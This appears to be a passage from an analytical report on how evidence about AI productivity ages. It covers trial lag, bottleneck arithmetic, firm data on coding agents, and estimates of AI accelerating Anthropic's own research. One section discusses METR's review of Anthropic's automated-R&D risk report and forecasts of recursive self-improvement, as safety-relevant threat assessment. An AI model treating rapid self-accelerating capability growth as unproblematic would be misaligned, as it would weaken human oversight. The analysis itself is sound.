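| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, customer support | GPT-3 (2020) | 2020–2021 | April 2023 | GPT-4 | 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consulting | GPT-4 (March 2023) | May–June 2023 | September 2023 | GPT-4 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
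| Becker and colleagues, programming | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) and 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | February–June 2025 | July 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | – | – |

Sorting these studies by journal date puts the models they tested in the wrong order. The consulting study reached a journal eight months after METR published its trial, but it used GPT-4, which is nearly two years older than the Claude 3.7 Sonnet in METR's trial.

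The consulting study was unusually current when it first came out, because GPT-4 was still the best model available to the public. Harvard's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) says that almost no rigorous evidence then existed on how AI affected professional performance, which may help explain why people still cite the study so often. By the time it appeared in a journal, GPT-4 was three years old. The journal caused little of that delay, since it received the manuscript in December 2025 and published it 12 weeks later.

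METR published its trial within weeks of collecting the last data, but Anthropic had already released successors to both models. OpenAI released GPT-5 the following month.

### Where the delay comes from

Most of the delay between a model's release and the publication of a study testing it seems to arise before the manuscript reaches a journal. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026 that tested language models, many of them on medical tasks. The newest model in each was a median of 474 days old when the work appeared online. For 545 journal articles with usable dates, a median of 299 days passed between the model's release and the journal's receipt of the manuscript. Another 137 days passed before publication, and faster peer review could shorten only this second period.

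Among the 2026 publications whose model had a known successor, 97% appeared after that successor's release. The share is still 94% if publications whose model had no known successor are counted as up to date. Gabashvili also cites research on 62 models which found that newer models go out of scientific use sooner. The same delay may therefore leave a study more model generations behind than it once did.

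Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, audited 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study had a median age of 281 days. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the models tested already had a successor. Only three studies had clearly repeated any of their tests with a newer model. Iacono chose the studies by hand to cover a wide range of subjects, so these numbers don't represent research as a whole. No second person checked the coding.

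Most of the studies in these audits tested models by themselves. The best evidence on trials comes from medicine. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, found that the typical randomized trial tested a model released 21 months before the trial's publication, compared with three months for the typical preprint. After adjusting for publication date, they estimated that trials used models about 14 months older than other studies did. With a different statistical method, they estimated a difference of only five months, which could have been due to chance after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

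Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the age of the models in trials more to the choice of model than to the time a trial takes. In 62% of the trials, the newest model tested came from a family that its developer had stopped updating, such as GPT-3.5. The other trials were no further behind than other kinds of research, but there were only 22 of them. The main measure also appears to be calculated as if researchers used the latest version of whatever family they named. If so, a slow trial that began with an early version of GPT-4 would look more current than it was.

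One suggestion is to design trials so that researchers can replace the model when a better one comes out. This would keep the results more current, but the estimate would average over several models unless the trial was large enough to study each one separately.

### How far behind the best models

A model's age is a rough guide to how outdated a study is, because researchers can choose a weak model on the day a strong one comes out. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured the difference in ability instead. They searched OpenAlex, a catalog of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "ChatGPT" or "large language model", and found 112,303. An AI model read the titles and abstracts and kept 18,574 papers that had tested a named language model on a practical task, such as diagnosis or coding, and reported a numerical result. They could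 calculate a gap for 12,668 of these:

gap = score of the best model available on the test date − score of the best model in the paper

The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about half the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and it grew by about 4 points a year. A model with an index score of 150 would be expected to score 72% on the ARC-AGI puzzles, while a model 10.45 points lower on the index would be expected to score 23%.

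The size of the gap depends heavily on a guess about when researchers ran their tests. Only 18% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyze gave a test date. For the rest, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead would lower the median gap to 3.83 points, because the best model available on the earlier test date would be weaker. Assuming no delay would raise it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that gave a test date and whose model had a score, the median gap was 3.52 points. A model that far behind would still solve about 56% of the puzzles.

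The figure of 3.52 should not be applied to every paper. Medical papers gave a test date much more often than coding papers did (28% against 5%), and researchers who record the date may also be more careful to use a recent model. The gap at the test date also leaves out any progress between testing and publication. The estimate that assumes no delay, which is the largest, is closer to the gap at publication.

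Delay doesn't explain all of the gap. Many researchers tested a weaker model when a stronger one from the same company was already available, such as GPT-3.5 after the release of GPT-4. Gringras and Salahshoor also treated "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 whenever a paper didn't specify the version. When they took the date into account instead, the median gap fell to 9.01 points.

Readers could correct for an old model if papers made its age clear, but about half of the abstracts stated conclusions about AI in general rather than about the model tested.

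If weak models were the main reason for negative findings, papers with negative conclusions should have used models further behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor expected to find this but did not. The models in negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the frontier than those in positive papers, a difference that could easily be chance. This doesn't show that newer models would have produced the same results, because researchers may judge a model by what they expected of it at the time. Their audit measured how far models were from the frontier, but it did not repeat any of the tests to check whether the findings were correct.

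### How much a newer model helps

Merali, an economist at Yale, measured the effect of newer models by giving different models to similar people. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, most of them recruited online, did tasks such as analyzing an experiment or making slides. Merali randomly assigned each of them one of 13 models or no AI. Experienced professionals graded the work out of 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled the $15 base payment.

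Each year of progress in the models was associated with an 8% cut in the time a task took. At that rate, a task that takes an hour with one model would take about 47 minutes with a model released three years later. GPT-4 was also three years old when the consulting study reached a journal. On these numbers, an old trial would understate the time current AI saves but still be a rough guide.

The 8% is less certain than it looks, because Merali counted people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022. Even if every model saved the same amount of time, people without AI would be slower and would all be recorded at the earliest date. A line fitted to the data would then slope downward, so newer models would appear to save more time.

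Looking only at people who used AI avoids this problem. Among them, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model was associated with 6% less time, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% less to 6% more. The experiment is therefore fairly weak evidence that people work faster with better models.

On tasks that mainly involved analysis and writing, Merali also graded the quality of answers that the models produced without human help. These improved by about half a grade for each tenfold increase in computing power, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. But people using the models averaged about 4.35, whichever model they used. They improved the weaker models' answers and made the strongest models' answers worse. The estimate is still consistent with a small improvement in assisted work, of up to about a quarter of a grade per tenfold increase.

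If the people using a model limit the quality of the finished work, a study that measured quality with an old model may stay accurate for longer than a benchmark score. That would change if people learned when not to edit the AI's answer. Many of Merali's participants could have earned more by submitting a strong model's answer unedited. Similarly, the consultants at BCG got their best grades on the product task when they didn't change GPT-4's answers.

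The participants could use AI only through a text chat with limited access to other tools. To make slides or fill in a spreadsheet, they had to carry out most of the AI's suggestions themselves. AI raised their total earnings by only $0.34 a minute on tasks like these, compared with $1.58 on analysis and writing. Merali acknowledges that this set-up may underestimate what the models can do.

People may gain much more from a newer model when it can act as an agent. On METR's fixed research task, a model only a few months newer cut the time people needed by about 45%. This suggests that a trial of agents could become outdated much faster than a trial of chatbots, although neither the 45% nor the 8% is a general rate.

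The age of the evidence can also make a large difference to economic forecasts. Merali took two figures from Acemoglu's calculation, the share of tasks exposed to AI and the share of costs that goes to labor, and multiplied them by a productivity effect of 175%, projected for models five years ahead:

0.199 × 0.57 × 1.75 ≈ 20%

This is the estimated rise in US productivity over a decade, assuming AI is profitable to use for all the exposed tasks. With the 27% effect from the early studies, the same calculation gives about 3%.

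However, the 175% figure builds on a doubtful finding that AI raised people's average earnings per minute by 81%, although the average time per task fell by only about two minutes out of 27, which could easily be chance. A few very fast workers can produce this mismatch. If ten people each earn $15 in 25 minutes, and one instead finishes in 3 minutes, average earnings per minute rise by 73% but the average time falls by only 9%. Even if the older estimate is too low, the newer one may be wrong.

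### Findings that age more slowly

Economists can reply that many of their findings don't depend on a particular model. Whichever model a company uses, someone has to review the AI's work, and the company needs time to reorganize. Iacono similarly proposes that claims about what AI can or can't do may change with the next release, while findings about trust, learning, adoption and the organization of work often last longer. Iacono has not tested this proposal.

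Some evidence suggests that the extra review work persists. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. In May 2026, more than a year after most of the work in METR's first trial, individual developers were still getting more done with AI. But review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains. These are company records, so they can't show how much of the increase AI caused.

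A newer model can make AI save time where an older one wasted it, even if checking the output takes just as long. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to make a change by hand. With an older model, it takes 45 minutes to get usable code and 27 minutes to check it, so AI makes the job 20% slower. A newer model produces the code in 15 minutes, and checking still takes 27, so the job takes 30% less time than it would by hand. A study of the older model would still be right about checking time but wrong about whether to use AI. Checking time could also fall if models became reliable enough for people to check only some of their work.

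The effect of AI also seems to vary between workers with newer models, as it did with the earliest ones. In the customer-support study, GPT-3 helped some agents far more than others. *Generative AI in Action* found a similarly uneven effect at Alibaba, where the fifth of agents at one end of the performance ranking replied about 12% faster with AI, while the fifth at the other end replied about 9% more slowly. It is therefore risky to apply an average gain to every worker, even if the model is new.

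Slow adoption is probably the best example of a finding that can last, because it depends on budgets, training and regulation as well as on AI. But people's habits can change quickly, as METR found when developers' reluctance to work without AI undermined its second trial. A survey of AI use can therefore go out of date almost as fast as a test of AI's abilities.

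## From faster tasks to firm output

A company can buy a much better AI model than the one in an old study and still produce little more than before, because its finished products depend on many tasks and AI may speed up only a few of them. Pass-through is the share of the gains on individual tasks that shows up in a firm's final output.

### The bottleneck formula

A simple formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, gives the effect on a whole process when one part of it gets faster:

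total speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

Here s is the share of the total time that the part used to take, and k is how many times faster that part has become. The expression in the outer brackets is the time the same work now takes, as a fraction of the old time.

Suppose a software team spends 30% of its time writing code, so s = 0.3. If AI makes coding twice as fast, the same work takes 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 of the old time, and the team can do 1 ÷ 0.85 = 1.18 times as much. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, the work takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the old time, and the team can do 1.37 times as much.

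| Share of time affected | Output if that part is twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 times | 1.37 times | 1.43 times |
| 60% | 1.43 times | 2.17 times | 2.50 times |

Halving the time spent on 60% of the work saves as much time as cutting the time spent on 30% of it to zero. A firm may therefore gain more from a modest tool that helps with most of its work than from a powerful one that helps with a little.

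Going from twice to ten times the normal coding speed would be a huge improvement in AI, but it would raise this team's output by only another 16%. Pass-through would fall from 18%, when a 100% gain in coding speed raises output by 18%, to 4%, when a 900% gain raises it by 37%. A firm can have low pass-through without using AI badly, and a small gain in its output is weak evidence about how well AI does the task itself.

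### What executives report

The broadest firm-level evidence comes from Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*. Working with central banks, they surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not affected their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment.

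Some of these firms didn't use AI. If every non-user reported no effect on productivity, then about 84% of the firms that used AI also reported no effect.

An executive who reports no effect may have missed one. Sales per employee vary with prices, orders and staff turnover, so a 1% gain from AI would be very hard to see. The three-year period also includes many months when AI tools were much weaker.

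Light use is another likely reason. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Even if they got twice as much done in those hours, they would do only about 4% more in a 40-hour week. Their employees may use AI more.

Executives expected larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise their firm's productivity by 1.4% and its output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. So about half of the expected productivity gain would come from employing fewer people. US executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%. Even these effects are small for three years, and most of the executives predicting them had seen no effect so far.

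A survey like this can show how many firms say they use AI and what their managers think of it. Even the number of firms depends on the question asked, and Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. A survey is much worse at showing what AI caused. Firms that use AI are more productive than those that don't, but more productive firms are probably also quicker to try new tools.

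### Software firms and code review

Because firms adopt AI at different times, researchers can estimate its effect without relying on managers' opinions. Chen and Stratton (2026) did this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million events, including code changes, project records and calendar entries, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

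They used difference-in-differences to compare adopters with firms that had not yet adopted AI, and estimated separate effects for assistants that suggest code and for agents:

| Measure | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (could be chance) | +30% |
| Saved changes to code | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (could be chance) | +23% |
| Completed work | Small gain (could be chance) | Small gain (could be chance), probably below 12% |

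Chen and Stratton measured completed work by counting resolved "issues" and completed "epics". Issues are pieces of work, such as bug fixes, that count as done once the code is in use. Epics are whole projects or features. With agents, firms produced 30% more code but at most about 12% more completed work, so the percentage increase in completed work was no more than about 40% of the increase in code.

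The bottleneck formula explains only part of this gap. If every feature needed a fixed amount of code, firms that wrote 30% more code would also finish 30% more features. If the 30% figure is exact, code per completed issue must have risen by at least 16%. Some of the new code was therefore longer than necessary, had to be rewritten, was still waiting for approval, or did something that the firms did not record as an issue.

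Chen and Stratton trace the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. The formula assumes that people can move the time they save to other work that needs doing and that AI doesn't create extra work elsewhere, but neither was true here, at least at first.

Suppose a team's developers write 10 changes a week and its reviewers have time to check 11. With AI, the developers write 13. The team can now finish 11, a gain of 10%, and the other two join the queue every week. If each AI-written change also takes 10% longer to check, the reviewers can check only 10 a week, and the gain disappears.

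Counting issues would miss the gain if developers with AI took on bigger ones. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no sign that issues had become longer. Many engineers may also not use a tool their firm has bought, but that would shrink the measured effects on both code and completed work, so it can't easily explain the difference between them.

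The main doubt about using adoption timing is whether early and late adopters would have changed in the same way without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delay adoption at some firms more than others for reasons unrelated to the firms' growth. This is plausible, but well-run firms may get through these steps faster and also improve faster, which would make AI look better than it is. Firms in trouble might also rush to adopt AI to save money, which would make it look worse than it is.

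The bottleneck may also be temporary. Claude Code, one of the agents in the data, launched in February 2025, so the study covers little more than a year of its use. Firms could train more reviewers, let AI do some of the checking, or review low-risk code less carefully. The results are good evidence about the first months with agents, but they can't show how much firms will gain after they reorganize.

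### Gains for engineers and gains for their company

Coding agents may have done more for Microsoft. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers who adopted them merged 24% more pull requests, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. Merged pull requests are part of the product's code, so reviewers had not blocked the extra work.

The researchers used the output of engineers who never used the agents to predict what the adopters would have produced without them, based on how closely the two groups' output had moved together over the previous 15 months. As a check, they applied the same method as if the rollout had happened in October 2025. It showed a change of −1.1%, with an interval that easily included zero, so the method doesn't seem to produce gains where there are none.

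The 24% rise in merged pull requests at Microsoft is almost the same as the 23% rise in pull requests that Chen and Stratton found with agents. But only Chen and Stratton measured later stages of the work, so finished features at Microsoft could have risen much less than merged pull requests.

Comparing engineers within a company can also hide a shared bottleneck. Suppose two equal groups of engineers each merge 50 pull requests a week, and reviewers can handle only 100 in total. One group gets AI and submits more, so it takes up more of the reviewers' time and now merges 56, while the other group merges 44. The group with AI appears to be 27% more productive, but the company still merges 100. Nobody has shown that this happened at Microsoft, but the study's design could not rule it out. Chen and Stratton avoid this problem by comparing whole firms.

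Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's output in weeks of heavier and lighter agent use. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used one on at least five days. The researchers treat this result as a correlation. Engineers with a lot of coding to do in a given week would both use the agent more and merge more changes, even if the agent didn't help, so the result doesn't show that everyone could gain 50% by using an agent every day.

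The gain at Microsoft did not fade, but Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite earlier research on open-source projects in which the gain from Cursor disappeared by the third month. They suggest that newer tools may have longer-lasting effects, but the two studies also measured different things.

### Small online sellers in China

Some firms seem to gain much more. Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, studied sellers on a large Chinese shopping platform, which in 2024 added AI tools to the software sellers already used to run their stores. The tools write product titles, make images and videos, suggest products and suppliers, help with customer service, and compare a seller's results with competitors'. After a free month, they cost about $14 a month.

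Among firms with annual sales below 5 million yuan, or about $700,000, adopting the tools raised monthly sales by 51.6%. Most of the gain came from a 47% increase in orders. Sellers reached more customers, updated their products more often and spent less staff time on each order. The smallest firms had the largest percentage gains.

Barwick and colleagues combined difference-in-differences with **matching**, which pairs each adopter with similar firms that did not adopt. Matching removes only the differences that researchers can see in the data. Suppose two shops have identical sales, and the owner of one decides to expand. That owner may start using AI, find a cheaper supplier and work longer hours in the same month. Researchers who matched the two shops would then attribute the whole increase in sales to AI.

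Barwick and colleagues also used instrumental variables to deal with this, and those estimates confirmed the main result. That makes the ambitious-owner explanation less likely, provided the instrument affected sales only by changing which firms adopted the tools.

The gain may be large partly because a small shop has fewer bottlenecks. The owner can put a new product photo online without waiting for a colleague to approve it, and customers can respond the same day. A better listing can also bring in more customers, whereas the bottleneck formula only covers doing the same work faster. Some shops may also have started with poor photos and little idea of what customers wanted, so the tools had a lot to improve.

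The 51.6% gain is in sales, not profit, and for a very small shop it is not much money. The tools also drew on the platform's own data about customers and competitors, so the result reflects the value of both that data and AI. A shop that bought a general-purpose chatbot might gain far less.

Barwick and colleagues looked at whole product categories and concluded that the tools expanded the market, rather than simply helping adopters take customers from other shops, as the engineers in the example competed for reviewers. In categories where sellers and buyers had known least about each other, existing firms' sales rose more, and more new firms and products appeared.

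AI doesn't always help the weakest firms most. Barwick and colleagues cite research by Otis and others in which an AI business assistant helped successful entrepreneurs but hurt struggling ones. Both groups received similar advice but chose to follow different parts of it. The Chinese platform's tools automated much of the work, which may have left less room for poor choices.

### Pay and employment

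Workers may finish tasks faster without earning more or working fewer hours. Economist Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied this in Denmark by linking workers' answers about AI to data on their earnings and hours. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) summarizes their finding that, across 11 occupations, AI had raised productivity but had no significant effect on earnings or hours.

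Linking the data this way avoids asking people to guess how AI has changed their pay, but it doesn't remove selection bias and can't show where the productivity gains went. Employers might have kept the gains as profit or passed them on to customers, or workers might have used the time they saved to do their jobs more carefully.

Humlum and Vestergaard first called their paper "Large language models, small labor market effects". They revised it in March 2026 as "Still waters, rapid currents: Early labor market transformation under generative AI", according to the reference list of *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026). The new title puts more emphasis on change beneath the steady averages.

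An average close to zero can hide large changes for some people. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* describes a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others of US payroll records. The study found that employment fell by about 6% between late 2022 and mid-2025 among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment rose among older workers in the same occupations.

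Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of agents on employment at the software firms. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff, but their estimate for engineers was much less precise, and they could not rule out a fall of up to 13.8%. This is reasonable evidence against mass layoffs at these firms up to early 2026, but not against a meaningful drop in jobs for engineers.

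### Why AI companies are a special case

AI companies could gain far more from AI than most firms do. Their staff can use new models before anyone else, and much of their work is writing code and running experiments that computers can check, so both s and k in the bottleneck formula are probably unusually high. These companies also make the AI they use, so if it makes them more productive, the next version may arrive sooner. Their gains therefore matter for forecasts of AI's abilities, even if they are a poor guide to the rest of the economy.

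Anthropic has published the most figures about its own work. In January 2026, it reported in *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* that its engineers were each merging 67% more pull requests a day as use of Claude Code grew. *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers merged an average of eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

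The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of productivity. A developer who dictates every line to an AI may save no time, even though the AI writes 100% of the code. The eightfold increase in code per engineer is more informative, because Anthropic says this figure was constant from 2021 to 2024. But it is still a count of lines, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes the real productivity gain as unclear.

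Anthropic faced the same obstacle as Chen and Stratton's firms. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code, which Anthropic called a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

### Eight times as much code

The eightfold increase is the starting point for Kwa's estimate that coding agents more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He measured the gain as "researcher uplift", where an uplift of 3 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything three times as fast. His simplest model is a standard one in economics:

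research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If β was 0.5, and AI helped only with coding, then eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as much research. The result depends heavily on β, which Kwa says is quite uncertain. The uplift would be 1.9 if coding took up 30% of researchers' time and 4.3 if it took up 70%.

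The bottleneck formula treats code and other work like left and right shoes, which are useful only in pairs. If coding took up half of the time, even instant coding could only double output, so the formula doesn't allow for an eightfold increase in useful code. Anthropic's code increased eightfold, so either researchers can use extra code to replace some of their other work, or much of the extra code is not very useful.

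Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, which favors the first explanation. Under that assumption, it hardly matters how easily code can replace other work:

| How easily code replaces other work | Implied speedup in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Easily | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

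If code can't easily replace other work, researchers will spend less time coding as coding gets faster. To produce eight times as much code in that reduced time, they must code extremely quickly. If code is a good replacement, they will spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speedup is enough. The two effects almost cancel out. When Kwa also allowed for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

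The estimate is much more sensitive to what the extra lines contain. In METR's 2025 trial, the developers whose tasks Kwa could compare with and without access to AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they had access. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, Kwa's rough central estimate, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold after adjusting for wordiness, and the uplift falls to about 2. If half of the remaining code were also nearly worthless, the simple model would give an uplift of only about 1.5.

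Kwa considers an uplift below 2 unlikely and gives 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. He points out that code per person more than tripled between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Because AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, its wordiness probably explains little of the growth. But he acknowledges that people may write more code because it has become fun, even if it does little for their research.

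Even a large researcher uplift doesn't speed up AI progress by the same amount, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Kwa cites a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speedup = researcher uplift^0.55 × increase in computing power^0.45

Eight times as much code amounts to 2.8 times as much work by researchers, which speeds up research by a factor of about 1.8 if computing power stays the same. Allowing for wordy or useless code would lower the gains in both work and speed.

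### METR's estimate of research acceleration

METR's November 2026 assessment instead started by measuring how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Its main public measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company has not released. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

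This benchmark measure also comes close to measuring a firm's output, because Anthropic's product is better models. The usual objections to benchmarks still apply. METR is uncertain how well performance on well-specified tasks reflects broader real-world ability, and notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

METR found a smaller acceleration when it included models from all developers, with growth 1.4 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny describes two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less specialized for benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

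Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. Anthropic is a single company, and nobody can observe how fast it would have progressed without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though Lorica notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's redactions make this guess harder for outsiders to assess than the acceleration itself.

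Anthropic's interests could bias its evidence in either direction. It has a reason to make its gains look large because it sells AI tools and, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. It also has a reason to make them look small, because its own safety policy treats very rapid progress caused by AI as a warning sign. METR concluded that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

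Surveys of Anthropic's staff are weaker evidence. Kwa reports that in March 2026 the median respondent claimed to produce four times as much with AI. METR reviewed a different staff survey, in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and found that the results provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how badly people judge AI's effect on their own work.

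METR's estimate surprised some specialists. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz adds that people who looked only at released models could reasonably have concluded that progress had jumped once without otherwise speeding up. The unreleased models made the acceleration much clearer.

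If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimated how much more in three steps:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress.
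2. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, researchers need the square of that speedup, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so the speedup needed today is higher still, perhaps 10 times.

Cotra's figure is about four times Kwa's central estimate. Part of the difference may be real, since Kwa used data from the second quarter and counted only the help researchers get with coding. Cotra also had to assume that METR was right about the doubling and about how much of it AI caused. She calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, but notes that it is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic staff have informally reported. Kwa's estimate has a different weakness, because it depends on how much of the new code is useful. He thinks Anthropic could at least partly answer this with its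 internal data.

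## Helping a worker and doing the work alone

Kwa's and Cotra's figures describe how much more researchers get done with AI. Neither shows whether AI could do the research without them, which is what many forecasters of transformative AI most want to know. Their objection to using uplift trials as forecasts goes roughly like this:

1. AI becomes transformative when it can do most valuable work, or the research behind a major technology, without people.
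2. Uplift trials measure what people achieve with an AI tool.
3. How much a tool helps people is a poor guide to what it can do without them.
4. Uplift trials are therefore a poor way to forecast transformative capability.

Karnofsky's more detailed definition supports the opening premise, since it depends on whether AI could do most jobs unaided. But AI could also transform the world while people are still involved. At Anthropic, for example, AI seems to have sped up progress considerably, although people still run the research. If helping researchers leads to far better AI within a few years, then uplift is one route to transformative capability and is worth measuring.

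Trials measure people working with AI tools, but the difference between helping a worker and doing the work alone shrinks as people hand over whole tasks. In Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, many participants submitted ChatGPT's first answer unchanged. A programmer using a coding agent might only write the instructions and review the code.

Most of the argument depends on the claim that an AI's ability to help people is only weakly related to its ability to work alone. A simple model shows how that could happen.

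### How a slowdown can become a large gain

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes. With AI, writing the instructions and checking the answer take 15 minutes. AI succeeds with probability p, and whenever it fails, the person throws its work away and does the whole task by hand. The expected time in minutes is

15 + (1 − p) × 60

| AI's success rate | Expected time | Change in time | Work per hour |
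|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72 minutes | +20% | 0.83 times |
| 25% | 60 minutes | None | Same |
| 50% | 45 minutes | −25% | 1.33 times |
| 90% | 21 minutes | −65% | 2.86 times |
| 100% | 15 minutes | −75% | 4 times |

These numbers are only an illustration, and the 20% slowdown is close to METR's 19% by coincidence. AI saves time only if it succeeds on more than 25% of attempts (15 ÷ 60). A trial of the 5% model would correctly show that it wastes people's time, but would not show that a model ten times as reliable would save them a quarter of their time.

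Time savings can also be misleading when AI's success rate is already high. Improving from 90% to 100% saves only another 6 minutes, because the person still spends 15 minutes on instructions and checking. But once failures are rare enough, a company can stop checking. Suppose 10 of the 15 minutes go to checking, and an unnoticed failure takes 300 minutes to fix. Skipping the check then saves time if AI fails less than about 4% of the time. At a failure rate of 2%, a task takes an average of 11 minutes without checking and about 16 with it. Without checking, the person only writes instructions, and AI is close to doing the job alone.

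The formula leaves out several factors. A failed attempt may contain work worth keeping, which would make AI more useful than the formula implies. AI would be less useful if people missed its mistakes, as many of BCG's consultants did on the business case. Workers can also learn which tasks to keep for themselves, and checking may take longer as AI's mistakes become harder to spot.

### The same calculation with real tasks

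*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied this formula to an OpenAI benchmark of the same name. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their work in 44 occupations. A task might be to write a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and most come with files to read. Other professionals then compared AI's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which.

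On a subset of 220 tasks, the work took an expert an average of 404 minutes, according to the experts' own estimates. Reviewing AI's version took 109 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues imagined an expert who asks a model once, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if the model's work isn't good enough. They also calculated what would happen if the expert kept asking until the model succeeded:

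| Model | Success rate | Speed of AI alone | Expert who asks once | Expert who keeps asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as an expert without AI, but an expert who used it would have been only 1.12 times as fast. The first figure doesn't account for the quality of GPT-5's work, while the second includes the time a person spends reviewing and redoing that work.

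GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, would have made experts about 15% slower. GPT-5, released in summer 2025, would have saved them about 11% of their time. Retrying until the model succeeded would have helped with GPT-5 but wasted a lot of time with GPT-4o. Because GPT-4o succeeded about once in eight attempts, an expert would have had to review eight attempts on average, which alone takes more than twice as long as doing the task.

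These are calculations, and nobody timed experts using the models. They understate AI's usefulness in that graders rated about half of GPT-5's losing answers acceptable but weaker than the human's, and an expert might have improved those. They also leave out the harm from serious mistakes, which makes AI look more useful than it is. Graders considered about 3% of GPT-5's losing answers catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and insults to customers.

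### When people do worse than their tool

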